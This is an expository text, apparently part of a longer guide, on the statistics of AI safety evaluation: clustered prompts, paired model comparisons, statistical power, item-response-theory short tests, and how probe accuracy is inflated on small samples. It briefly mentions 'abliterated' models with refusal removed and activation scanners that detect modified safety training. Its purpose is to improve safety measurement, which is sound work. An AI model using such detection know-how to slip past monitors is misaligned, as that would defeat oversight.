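Many safety datasets don't record which prompts are related, so an evaluator has to look for them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every prompt with every other prompt in AdvBench (a widely used set of 520 harmful requests) and HarmBench. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a threshold, which they varied from 0.7 to 0.99. For comparison, they applied the same test to equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

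At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts were near-identical to another prompt, and at 0.99 over 11% were almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics sample. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85 against 3.5% in its comparison sample. A simple standard error is therefore probably much too small for AdvBench but may need only a modest correction for HarmBench.

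Similar wording doesn't show how strongly the results correlate, though. The design effect depends on the correlation between responses, which can differ between models. If a model refuses some versions of a request and complies with others more or less at random, each version gives useful information about it. Duplicates give some requests extra weight in the average, which can raise or lower the score and reduces its precision either way. Golchin and Wetter also argue that duplicates make safety look better than it is, but that would be true only if models handle the duplicated requests unusually well.

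*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) automatically groups prompts with similar meanings and treats the number of groups as the effective sample size. This assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every prompt in a group, so the estimate is conservatively low. When responses are available, the clustered standard error is a better guide because it uses the observed results to measure how correlated they are within each group.

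Whether a group of prompts is a cluster in this sense depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make, and the choice greatly changes the calculation. A new edition of XSTest built to the same plan would presumably have the same eight types of unsafe prompt. If the claim covers only those types, they add no uncertainty, and the evaluator can resample prompts separately within each type. If the claim covers a wider range of possible types, each type is a cluster, and the benchmark has only eight.

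### Redrawing whole clusters

A cluster bootstrap works like an item-level bootstrap, except that it draws whole clusters with replacement and keeps every item in each drawn cluster. Xu and colleagues used one for their housing-scam scenarios, which they grouped into 20 families. Each family describes one rental setting and has 15 versions, which combine five conditions (one legitimate and four kinds of fraud) with three styles of wording. For each of 10,000 resamples, they drew 20 families with replacement and kept all 15 versions of each.

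Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 58 of the 240 scam conversations, or 24.2%, with an interval from 13.3% to 37.1%. The simple formula would have given an interval less than half as wide, from about 18.8% to 29.6%. Judging by the widths, the 240 conversations gave about as much precision as 50 independent ones.

Correcting for clustering can also narrow an interval, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini. The model's intervention rate was 50.0%, with a cluster interval of 44.6% to 55.4%, while the simple formula gives 43.7% to 56.3%. The balanced design is probably the reason. Every family contains the same four kinds of fraud, so a model that always catches some kinds and misses others scores about the same in every family, which makes the cluster interval narrower.

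Xu and colleagues say that their intervals describe variation across the constructed scenarios and are not guarantees about deployment. Even within the benchmark, the families may not be independent. The 20 families are spread across only 12 fictional housing companies, and Pinecrest and Summit have three families each. If a model reacts to details shared by a company's families, it would be better to cluster by company than by family.

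The safest rule is to redraw at the highest level that would change if someone rebuilt the benchmark. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* tests this on simulated agent evaluations, which have scenarios, several configurations of each scenario, and repeated runs. A bootstrap that redrew only the runs reached 17% coverage. Redrawing the configurations as well raised it to 56%, and redrawing the scenarios too raised it to 95%.

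### Too few clusters

When the bootstrap redraws clusters, the sample size is the number of clusters, so having few clusters causes the same problems as having a short list. Even without rare failures, a 95% percentile interval from few clusters is too narrow for two reasons. The resamples underestimate the variance by a factor of (*c* − 1)/*c* for *c* clusters, and the percentiles correspond to a multiplier of about 1.96, which is smaller than the multiplier from the *t* distribution because it doesn't allow for uncertainty in the spread itself. With 20 clusters the interval is about 9% too narrow, and with five it is about 37% too narrow.

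Anglin's simulations show a similar loss of coverage. Each simulated person had an average of 30 texts, and classifier accuracy varied from person to person around 90%. The ordinary cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage in samples of up to 50 people, and it stayed below 90% with fewer than 20. A hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws people and then texts within each person, reached about 95% with 20 people once she added an imaginary person with one success and one failure.

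Anglin's result is consistent with Indeed's simulation, in which the nested bootstrap gave intervals that were too wide. With 30 texts per person in Anglin's setting, the extra variance from redrawing texts widens the interval by about 10%, which happens to offset the 9% lost by having only 20 clusters. With three texts per person, it would widen the interval by about 22%, and Anglin did find the hierarchical bootstrap too conservative when people contributed few texts. Indeed's simulation had 200 inputs, so there was no narrowing from a shortage of clusters to offset the extra width. Relying on the two errors to cancel is risky when cluster sizes differ from those in Anglin's simulation.

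For a fixed number of items, coverage falls steadily as the items come from fewer sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of math problems from templates, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs from public code repositories.

| 100 mathematics problems | Cluster bootstrap coverage |
|---|---|
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 97% |
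| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 85% |

On the software tasks, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 91% for eight repositories with five tasks each and zero for one repository with 40 tasks. Every resample of a single cluster is identical, so the interval has no width. Intervals that ignored the clusters were also too narrow. When the mathematics problems came from ten templates instead of 100, the simple interval kept nearly the same width while the true spread of scores tripled, and its coverage fell from 99% to 54%. The design effect predicted the loss of precision well, giving a standard error of 9.4 points for ten templates, compared with a measured 9.2.

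Few clusters and rare failures can occur together in safety research. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports results on refusal and harmful compliance from 1,680 responses, 84 for each of 20 items. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard test gave a *p*-value of 0.025, meaning that a result this extreme would be rare if there were no effect. A cluster bootstrap over the 20 items gave 0.18, which is far from conclusive. A small share of the resamples contained almost no harmful responses, and their standard errors were unstable. The paper treats 0.025 as the main result, partly because the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples. This supports the direction of the effect, but neither *p*-value is dependable with only 20 items, so the effect is best treated as provisional.

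Anglin's simulations support a more reliable method for a simple rate. The analyst multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/*t*)², where *t* is the *t* multiplier with degrees of freedom one less than the number of clusters, and uses the result as *n* in the Wilson formula. For 500 prompts from 20 templates with a within-template correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 13 and the effective sample size is 38, which the adjustment for 20 clusters reduces to 34. A harmful-response rate of 12% then has an interval of about 5% to 27%, compared with 9% to 15% if the Wilson formula treats the 500 prompts as independent.

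## How many prompts does a safety comparison need?

Most published safety claims compare models. For example, a developer announces that its new model refuses more harmful requests than the old one, or a leaderboard ranks one company's model above another's. Separate confidence intervals for the two scores aren't enough to evaluate such a claim, because they don't account for how often the models fail on the same prompts.

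### Two models on the same prompts

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 prompts once. A gives 12 harmful responses and B gives 18. Nine prompts produce a harmful response from both models, three from A only and nine from B only. Both models respond safely to the other 79.

A paired comparison uses the difference on each prompt. Let *d*ᵢ be 1 if only B's response to prompt *i* is harmful, −1 if only A's is, and 0 if both responses get the same label. The average difference *d̄* is 0.06, the 6-point gap between the two harmful-response rates. Miller gives its standard error as

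SE(paired) = √( Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ).

The standard error of the gap is 3.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 12.7 points. Because the interval includes zero, the data don't rule out that the two models are equally safe.

Someone who has only the two percentages must treat them as if they came from separate lists. The standard error of the gap is then √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 5.0 points, and the interval runs from −3.9 to 15.9. The paired formula subtracts 2 × SE_A × SE_B × *r* under the square root, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' labels (0.55 in the example). A list with many difficult prompts raises both models' rates but changes the gap much less, and pairing removes that shared variation.

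*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared paired and unpaired designs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Across 40 comparisons, the unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala credits the unpaired sample-size formula to Miller, but Miller's formula includes the covariance between the models.

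The paired bootstrap draws 100 prompts with replacement, keeps both models' responses to each drawn prompt, and recomputes the gap. In the example, this gives an interval of about −1 to 13 points. Almost exactly 2.5% of resamples have B ahead of A, so the lower end comes out as −1 in some runs and 0 in others. Drawing separate prompts for A and B, an easy mistake to make in code, would bring back the wide unpaired interval. If the prompts come in clusters, the analyst resamples whole clusters and keeps both models' responses to every prompt in them.

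### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models' labels differ, here 12. If the models are equally safe, A and B are equally likely to be the one labeled unsafe on each of these prompts. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 9, in either direction, is then 2 × 299/4,096, or about 0.15. This is the exact *p*-value, and it is well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

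A large-sample version of the test compares (9 − 3)²/12 = 3 with a chi-squared distribution and gives *p* = 0.08. With a standard correction for small counts it gives 0.15, like the exact test. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of machine-written text, uses the exact test when fewer than 25 cases differ. That rule suits safety lists, where models often differ on a dozen prompts or fewer. The choice of test can matter even on large benchmarks. Kotawala compared Gemma 7B with Llama 3 8B on 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a common-sense reasoning benchmark. The gap was 0.46 points, with *p* = 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test.

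The published rates of 12% and 18% are not enough to run the paired test. If B failed every prompt that A failed, the models would differ on six prompts and *p* would be 0.03. If they never failed the same prompt, they would differ on 30 prompts and *p* would be 0.36. If evaluators publish each model's label for each prompt, anyone can run the test against a later model.

### Power and the smallest detectable gap

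A *p*-value of 0.15 is weak evidence that the models are equally safe, because a study of 100 prompts would often miss a gap of this size. If B's true rate were 6 points above A's and the models overlapped as in the example, such a study would detect a significant difference only about 42% of the time. This probability of detecting a true difference of a given size is called the study's power.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study would find with a chosen power, usually 80%. For a gap *δ*, the number of prompts needed is

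*n* = (*z*(*α*/2) + *z*(*β*))² × Var(*d*) / *δ*².

With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. For yes-or-no labels with one response per prompt, Var(*d*) is the share of prompts on which the models differ minus the squared gap, here 0.12 − 0.0036 = 0.1164. So *n* = 7.85 × 0.1164 / 0.0036, or about 250 prompts. An unpaired study would need about 550 per model. The exact McNemar test is a little stricter than the formula, so it would need somewhat more prompts.

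This calculation assumes that the true gap equals the observed one, but the true gap may well be smaller. If it is 3 points and A alone still fails on 3% of prompts, the comparison needs about 780 prompts. An evaluator should therefore choose *δ* before the test, as the smallest difference that would change a decision. With only 100 prompts, a true 6-point gap usually reaches significance only when the observed gap is larger than 6 points, so studies that report a significant gap will usually overstate it.

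The table shows the number of prompts needed, calculated by rearranging the formula. The calculations assume that model A has a harmful-response rate of 12%, that 3% of prompts get a harmful response from A but not from the other model, and that each model answers every prompt once.

| Prompts | Smallest detectable gap | Model B's rate at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 points | 45% |
| 50 | 18 points | 30% |
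| 100 | 11 points | 23% |
| 250 | 6.1 points | 18% |
| 500 | 3.9 points | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 15% |

The formula overstates the power of comparisons that use the shortest prompt lists. The exact test can't give a *p*-value below 0.05 unless the models differ on at least six prompts. With 20 prompts, it detects a 33-point gap only about 60% of the time and needs a gap of about 42 points for 80% power. With ten prompts, as in at least one published result about refusals, six disagreements in the same direction amount to a 60-point gap.

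Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a 3-point difference. The example assumes graded scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, but safety scores are rarely spread that way, so Miller's formula is a better guide than the round number. The formula also accounts for repeated responses. In another example, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points, though the gain would be much smaller for a model that answers most prompts consistently.

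Kotawala tested the paired formula on three real pairs of models by drawing 1,000 samples of the prescribed size for each pair. McNemar's test found the difference in about 80% of the samples, as intended. Cohen's textbook formula, G*Power and a widely used R package return the sample size for one of two independent groups. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation gives too few questions for a paired comparison, because it adjusts the variance of one model's score, while the difference includes the variance of both. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 questions, but the correct number is 1,028.

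When prompts are clustered, the number needed is multiplied by the design effect. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro top ten. If the questions were independent, four of the gaps would be too small to detect with 80% power using the benchmark's 12,032 questions. Treating the 14 subjects as clusters raised this to six.

### Comparing models that rarely fail

Halving a harmful-response rate of 1% changes the result on only about one prompt in 200. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates the power of eight well-known safety test sets to detect this change. It ranges from 15% for XSTest's 250 safe prompts to 59% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. AdvBench has 23% power and HarmBench has 19%. The calculation uses only the number of prompts in each set and an assumed rate, so it doesn't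 measure the sets' quality, and two of the sets don't measure harmful responses at all. Reaching 80% power takes 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test.

Those figures assume that the models answered different prompts. Pairing their answers to the same prompts would reduce the number needed. In the best case, the less safe model fails on every prompt that the safer model fails on, and the models differ on just 0.5% of prompts. The formula then gives about 1,560 prompts, which is still more than any list in the first section's table contains.

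Showing that a model's failure rate is low takes far fewer prompts than showing that it is lower than another model's. By the rule of three, no failures on 300 independent prompts is good evidence that the failure rate on similar prompts is below 1%. But 300 prompts are not enough for a developer to claim that the rate is half the previous model's.

### Many models and many categories

A test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a difference when none exists, so someone who runs many tests will find some by chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates that 60 tests with no real effect should produce about three false positives.

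Comparing every pair of *K* models takes *K*(*K* − 1)/2 tests, or 45 for ten models. If all ten were equally safe, 45 tests at the 5% level would produce 2.25 false positives on average. The probability of at least one would be 90% if the tests were independent, but it is about 63% because each model appears in nine of them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 45 pairs a *p*-value must be below 0.0011. This keeps the probability of any false positive at 5% or less but requires more prompts. Detecting the 6-point gap with 80% power would take about 540 prompts instead of 250. With 250 prompts, the smallest detectable gap would rise from 6.1 to about 10 points. Holm's method also limits this probability to 5% and loses less power. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above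 its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, states the adjustment. With *M* tests and the *p*-values sorted from smallest to largest, the adjusted value for the *i*-th is

*q*(*i*) = the smallest value of *p*(*j*) × *M* / *j* over all *j* ≥ *i*, capped at 1.

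Suppose an evaluator compares two models in eight harm categories and gets the *p*-values below.

| Category | Uncorrected *p* | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Fraud | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.084 | 0.048 |
| Self-harm | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.053 |
| Weapons | 0.045 | 0.360 | 0.225 | 0.090 |
| Four others | 0.20 or more | 1 | 0.80 or more | 0.20 or more |

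Without correction, four categories show a significant difference. Bonferroni and Holm leave one, and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves two. The choice depends on how harmful a false positive would be. Bonferroni or Holm is appropriate for a public statement that a model is less safe in some category, while an occasional false lead is acceptable in an internal search for categories worth a closer look.

Category results also use fewer prompts. XSTest, for example, has 25 unsafe prompts of each type. When two models are compared on one type, the smallest significant difference under the exact test is six disagreements, all in the same direction, or a 24-point gap. After a Bonferroni correction for eight types, it is nine disagreements, or 36 points. A chart of harm categories with 25 prompts each can therefore reveal little beyond very large differences between models.

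Confidence intervals need a similar adjustment if readers will compare several of them. Arawjo simulated comparisons among 3 to 20 models or prompts and recommends the Šidák correction for sets of fewer than 100 items. This correction sets each interval's error rate at 1 − 0.95^(1/*M*), almost the same as Bonferroni's 0.05/*M*. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead describes all the models' scores with one random-effects model, related to NIST's mixed models, and extends it to clustered questions.

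The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library, compares nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including a 1.3-point gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. The analysis used published accuracy figures, so it couldn't pair the models' answers to each question. A paired analysis might have found significant differences between some of these models.

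### Item response theory

In the first example, 88 of the 100 prompts contributed nothing to McNemar's test because both models responded the same way. An evaluator who knew in advance which prompts tend to separate models could run only those and avoid most of the work.

Item response theory is a statistical method for finding such prompts. It comes from educational testing, and *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) was an early application to language software. The version used in recent safety research gives each model *m* an ability *θ*ₘ and each item *j* a difficulty *b*ⱼ and a discrimination *a*ⱼ. The probability of a safe response is

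P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ⱼ))).

Difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely, and discrimination determines how sharply that chance changes around this point. Suppose two models have abilities 0 and 1, and an item has difficulty 0.5. If the item's discrimination is 3, the models respond safely 18% and 82% of the time, so one response provides a good deal of evidence about which model it came from. If the discrimination is 0.3, the rates are 46% and 54%, and one response provides almost no evidence.

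Software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of many models' responses. An item's Fisher information, *a*ⱼ²P(1 − P), measures how much the item helps to estimate a model's ability, and is largest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. An evaluator can use Fisher information to choose the items for a short, fixed test. In computerized adaptive testing, the software instead picks the most informative item for the current estimate of the model's ability, records the response, updates the estimate and picks again.

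Ability differs from the harmful-response rate. Once the item parameters are known, it depends on the count of safe responses, each weighted by its item's discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different abilities. The raw failure rate on a chosen set can't replace the benchmark's rate either, because the set leaves out the easiest and hardest items. Researchers have to convert the short-test result into a score for the full benchmark.

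### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

The largest study of this kind for safety, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), collected one response per item from up to 192 models on 5,255 items at temperature 0. The items come from eight benchmarks covering harmful requests, truthfulness and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The study kept 5,067 items after removing those without valid scores and those on which all models scored the same.

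To test whether a short set can replace the full one, they randomly split the models 20 times, putting 75% in a calibration group and the rest in a test group. For each split, they used only the calibration group to estimate the item parameters and choose the items, then predicted the full scores of the test models. They compared the chosen items with random sets of the same size, using the same method to convert results into full scores. This is a fair design because the random sets also benefit from the calibration.

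The benchmarks fell into three groups, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A fixed 25-item test for each group gave these results on the test models. Error is the root mean squared error, a typical distance between the predicted and full scores. Rank correlation is 1 when the short and full tests order the models identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

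| Group | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The three tests together contain 75 items, about 1.5% of the suite. Adaptive tests of about ten items did similarly well on three individual benchmarks: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (over-refusal). Their error was 18–34% lower than that of ten randomly chosen items, and they used 97–99% fewer items than the full benchmarks.

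Most of that saving comes from accepting a larger error, and a random sample could also be smaller if a larger error were acceptable. The error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so 25 adaptively chosen items are about as precise as 44 random ones for refusal strictness and 27 for contextual harm. The advantage of adaptive selection also gets smaller as more items are used. With 50 items per benchmark, random selection matched or beat it on five of the eight.

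If the scores run from 0 to 1, as they seem to, an error of 0.047 is 4.7 points. If two models' errors were independent, the gap between their scores would then have an error of about 6.6 points, which is larger than the 6-point gap between A and B. The researchers' post about *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the error as about 5% of a standard deviation, but the paper doesn't give that figure, and its correlation of 0.94 corresponds to an error of about a third of a standard deviation.

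The study also reports that a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models. This is less surprising given that the models range from one billion to about a trillion parameters, so most pairs are far apart, and that a pair counted as separated if the test distinguished it on at least one of the eight benchmarks.

A more lasting result is that averaging HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard cancels part of what each measures. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so their abilities on the two benchmarks have a correlation of about −0.7. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging all eight benchmarks, 25 random items reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.65, a bigger gain than any method of choosing items achieved. However, reversing the scores counts refusals of harmless requests as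 better, so the resulting average measures strictness rather than overall quality.

### Six benchmarks at ICML

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (ICML 2026), Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues used six benchmarks. They took the responses for four from HELM Safety and collected responses for the other two themselves. The number of models ranged from 29 to 82. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they held out ten models, chose items using the others, and measured how well a short test ranked the ten. Their adaptive method comes from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which developed it for capability tests.

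The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and how well the same number of random items did.

| Benchmark | Full length | Items needed | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
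| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The headline saving of 99.9% comes from AIR-Bench, though the abstract on the conference's page for *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* gives 99.7%. On HarmBench, choosing items brought no benefit. On SafetyBench, random selection was clearly better at this length and reached 0.90 with about 556 items. One likely reason is that the researchers estimated two parameters for each of 11,435 items from the responses of fewer than 29 models. Jiang et al. (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that small or unusually distributed sets of models can distort the method's conclusions.

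Spagliardi and colleagues measure only the ranking of models, not the error in their scores, and a correlation of 0.90 is a loose standard for comparing models with adjacent ranks. If a short test of ten models swapped the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94, even though all five of those comparisons would be wrong. Their short tests can separate safer models from less safe ones in a mixed group, but they can't show whether a model has improved on its predecessor, for which the paired calculation still applies.

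They also argue that ability separates models whose raw scores are all near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models score above 0.95, and their abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. But on 1,000 prompts, a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one, so the raw counts already separate these two models clearly. When two models have one and two failures, the order of their abilities depends on which prompts they failed and on discriminations estimated from a handful of failures across all the models.

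### Items chosen on one set of models

Choosing the most informative items from thousands favours those that look informative partly by chance, so the chosen set can look much better than it is unless it is checked on other models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, estimated the item parameters separately in each, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

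Both studies made that check on models held out at random. The roster of 192 includes 36 Qwen models, 19 from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI, many of them versions of the same system, so most models in a random quarter have close relatives in the calibration group. The results therefore show that the chosen items work for another Qwen or another Llama, but not that they work for a developer with no models in the calibration group or for models released later. A stricter test would hold out one developer at a time, or calibrate on older models and test on newer ones, and neither study reports having done so.

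Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept this limit and write that future models will need their own calibration. Spagliardi and colleagues similarly describe the item parameters as properties of the models they tested, not of the prompts.

Both methods discard or avoid prompts that nearly every model handles well, since these can't separate the models in the calibration group. This is a problem for safety because a new model might fail on such prompts, for instance if a change in its training weakened a refusal that all earlier models shared. The short test would contain few or none of those prompts, so its prediction of the full score would be too favourable. A fixed list of 25 items is also easy to train on, deliberately or not.

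Whenever the model is new, an evaluator can run a small random sample of the full benchmark alongside the chosen items as a safeguard. With 100 random prompts, the standard error at a 12% harmful-response rate is about 3 points, which is small enough to reveal a large error in the short test's prediction. If the two estimates differ by much more than their combined error, the evaluator should run the full benchmark and recalibrate.

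## Why can a predictor look accurate on a few dozen prompts?

Testing how a model behaves takes many prompts and a reliable judge, so researchers look for easier-to-measure signals that predict the result. For example, a probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. It might predict which prompts will produce a harmful response. Other measures summarise the activations to predict whether a whole model is safe. Researchers usually report the accuracy of these predictions as an AUROC or as a correlation with observed behaviour, often from a few dozen prompts or a dozen models.

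Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) announced a predictor of this kind, a scanner that compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts in 10 to 40 seconds. According to the post, safety training separates the two kinds of prompt "with high statistical confidence (4–8σ separation)", and companies can use the scanner to block unsafe models before deployment. The post gives no confidence intervals, but Messenger (2026) published them for the same scanner in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, and 62% include the scanner's pass mark.

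A predictor can look accurate on a few dozen prompts by luck. AUROC varies a lot between samples that small, and a probe with thousands of inputs can fit almost any labels on them. Researchers who try many layers, directions or thresholds on the same prompts also tend to keep one that scored well partly by chance.

### The spread of a useless score

AUROC measures how often a positive prompt, such as one that drew a harmful response, scores higher than a negative one. With ten prompts of each kind, each prompt is in a tenth of the comparisons, so one unusual score can change the AUROC by up to 0.1.

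If a score has nothing to do with the labels, its AUROC averages 0.5. For *m* positive and *n* negative prompts, its standard deviation is

√( (*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*) ).

A useless score has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but with only ten harmful and ten safe responses, the standard deviation is 0.13, and about 7% of useless scores reach 0.7 or more. The size of the rarer class limits the precision. With 100 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.06 if the responses are split evenly, but 0.09 if 12 are harmful and 88 are safe.

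*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tests whether automated scores can distinguish safety-trained models from "abliterated" versions, which have had the internal direction linked to refusal removed. For each of three model sizes, it compares ten runs of the safe version with ten of the abliterated one. A score for unprompted bizarre behaviour had an AUROC of 0.83 for the smallest model (interval 0.65 to 0.97), 0.39 for the middle one (0.18 to 0.64) and 0.54 for the largest (0.35 to 0.73). The first result may be real, since a useless score would reach 0.83 less than 1% of the time, but it didn't carry over to the other sizes. A team that had tested only the smallest model might have concluded that the score worked. The intervals come from resampling runs, so they don't show how much the scores would vary across scenarios.

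A second score in the same study, for generally concerning behaviour, separated the two versions perfectly in 10 of 12 comparisons, each with a bootstrap interval of 1.000 to 1.000. These intervals have no width because resampling perfectly separated runs cannot produce a wrongly ordered pair, just as resampling 100 safe responses cannot produce a harmful one. The true AUROC could still be below 1. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a score with a true AUROC of 0.95 would perfectly separate ten runs from ten others nearly one time in five.

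Formulas for the interval have problems too. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated diagnostic tests with a true AUROC of 0.9 on 20 patients and 20 healthy people. Three common intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. An interval calculated on the log-odds scale kept its coverage, but nobody can compute it when the observed AUROC is exactly 1. For two groups of equal size with *N* cases in total, they propose the simpler

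AUROC ± 1.96 √( AUROC × (1 − AUROC) / (0.75*N* − 1) ),

with a small extra margin when *N* is small. This formula is unsuitable for rare failures. When one group was nine times as large as the other, its median coverage fell to 76%.

### More dimensions than prompts

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. A typical activation has 4,096 numbers, so finding weights that reproduce the labels of 40 prompts means solving 40 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless some prompt's activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have an exact solution for every possible set of labels. A probe with those weights has an AUROC of 1 on the 40 prompts, even if the harmfulness labels were assigned at random.

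A predictor can easily fit a small sample by chance even in far fewer dimensions. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that for 40 points in 20 dimensions, with no special alignment, a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two classes in exactly half of all possible labellings.

Medical statisticians have long used a rule of thumb of at least ten events (for example, deaths) per predictor. Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021) discuss the rule, and recent evidence that the right number depends on the case, in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers and has 20 harmful responses to learn from has about 0.005 events per predictor. Penalties that keep the weights small reduce overfitting, but accuracy on the prompts used for fitting is still not a fair estimate of accuracy on new ones.

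Many safety researchers use a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and uses the difference as a direction. This method fits no weights one by one, but it still absorbs chance. Suppose the two classes don't differ at all and the activations vary equally and independently in *d* dimensions. With *n* prompts per class, each class average misses its true centre by a little in every dimension, and the fitted direction points exactly along those accumulated misses. Measured on the same prompts, the distance between the classes along this direction is about

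√( 2*d* / *n* )

standard deviations. With 16 prompts per class, this gives 1.1 for 10 dimensions, 2.5 for 50 and 3.5 for 100. On new prompts the average distance would be zero. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the effective *d* is usually much smaller than 4,096, but the inflation shrinks only as the number of prompts grows.

### Keeping the luckiest layer

Suppose a researcher has one useless score for each of 30 layers and reports the best. With ten prompts of each kind, a useless score's AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. The highest of 30 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best AUROC averages 0.5 + 2.04 × 0.13, or about 0.77.

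| Positive + negative prompts | Standard deviation of a useless AUROC | Average best of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 25 + 25 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 100 + 100 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 200 + 200 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for picking the best of many scores. For an AUROC of 0.77 on 20 prompts, the formula from Kottas and colleagues gives 0.55 to 0.99, which excludes 0.5 even though the score here is the best of 30 useless ones. The interval would be valid for a score chosen in advance.

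Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so their AUROCs are correlated and searching over them gives fewer independent chances of a high AUROC by luck. If every pair of layers had AUROCs with a correlation of 0.8, the average best of 30 would fall from 0.77 to about 0.62. But few studies search only over layers. Researchers may also vary the position in the prompt, the fitting method and the penalty. With 1,000 independent useless combinations and ten prompts of each kind, the best AUROC would average about 0.90.

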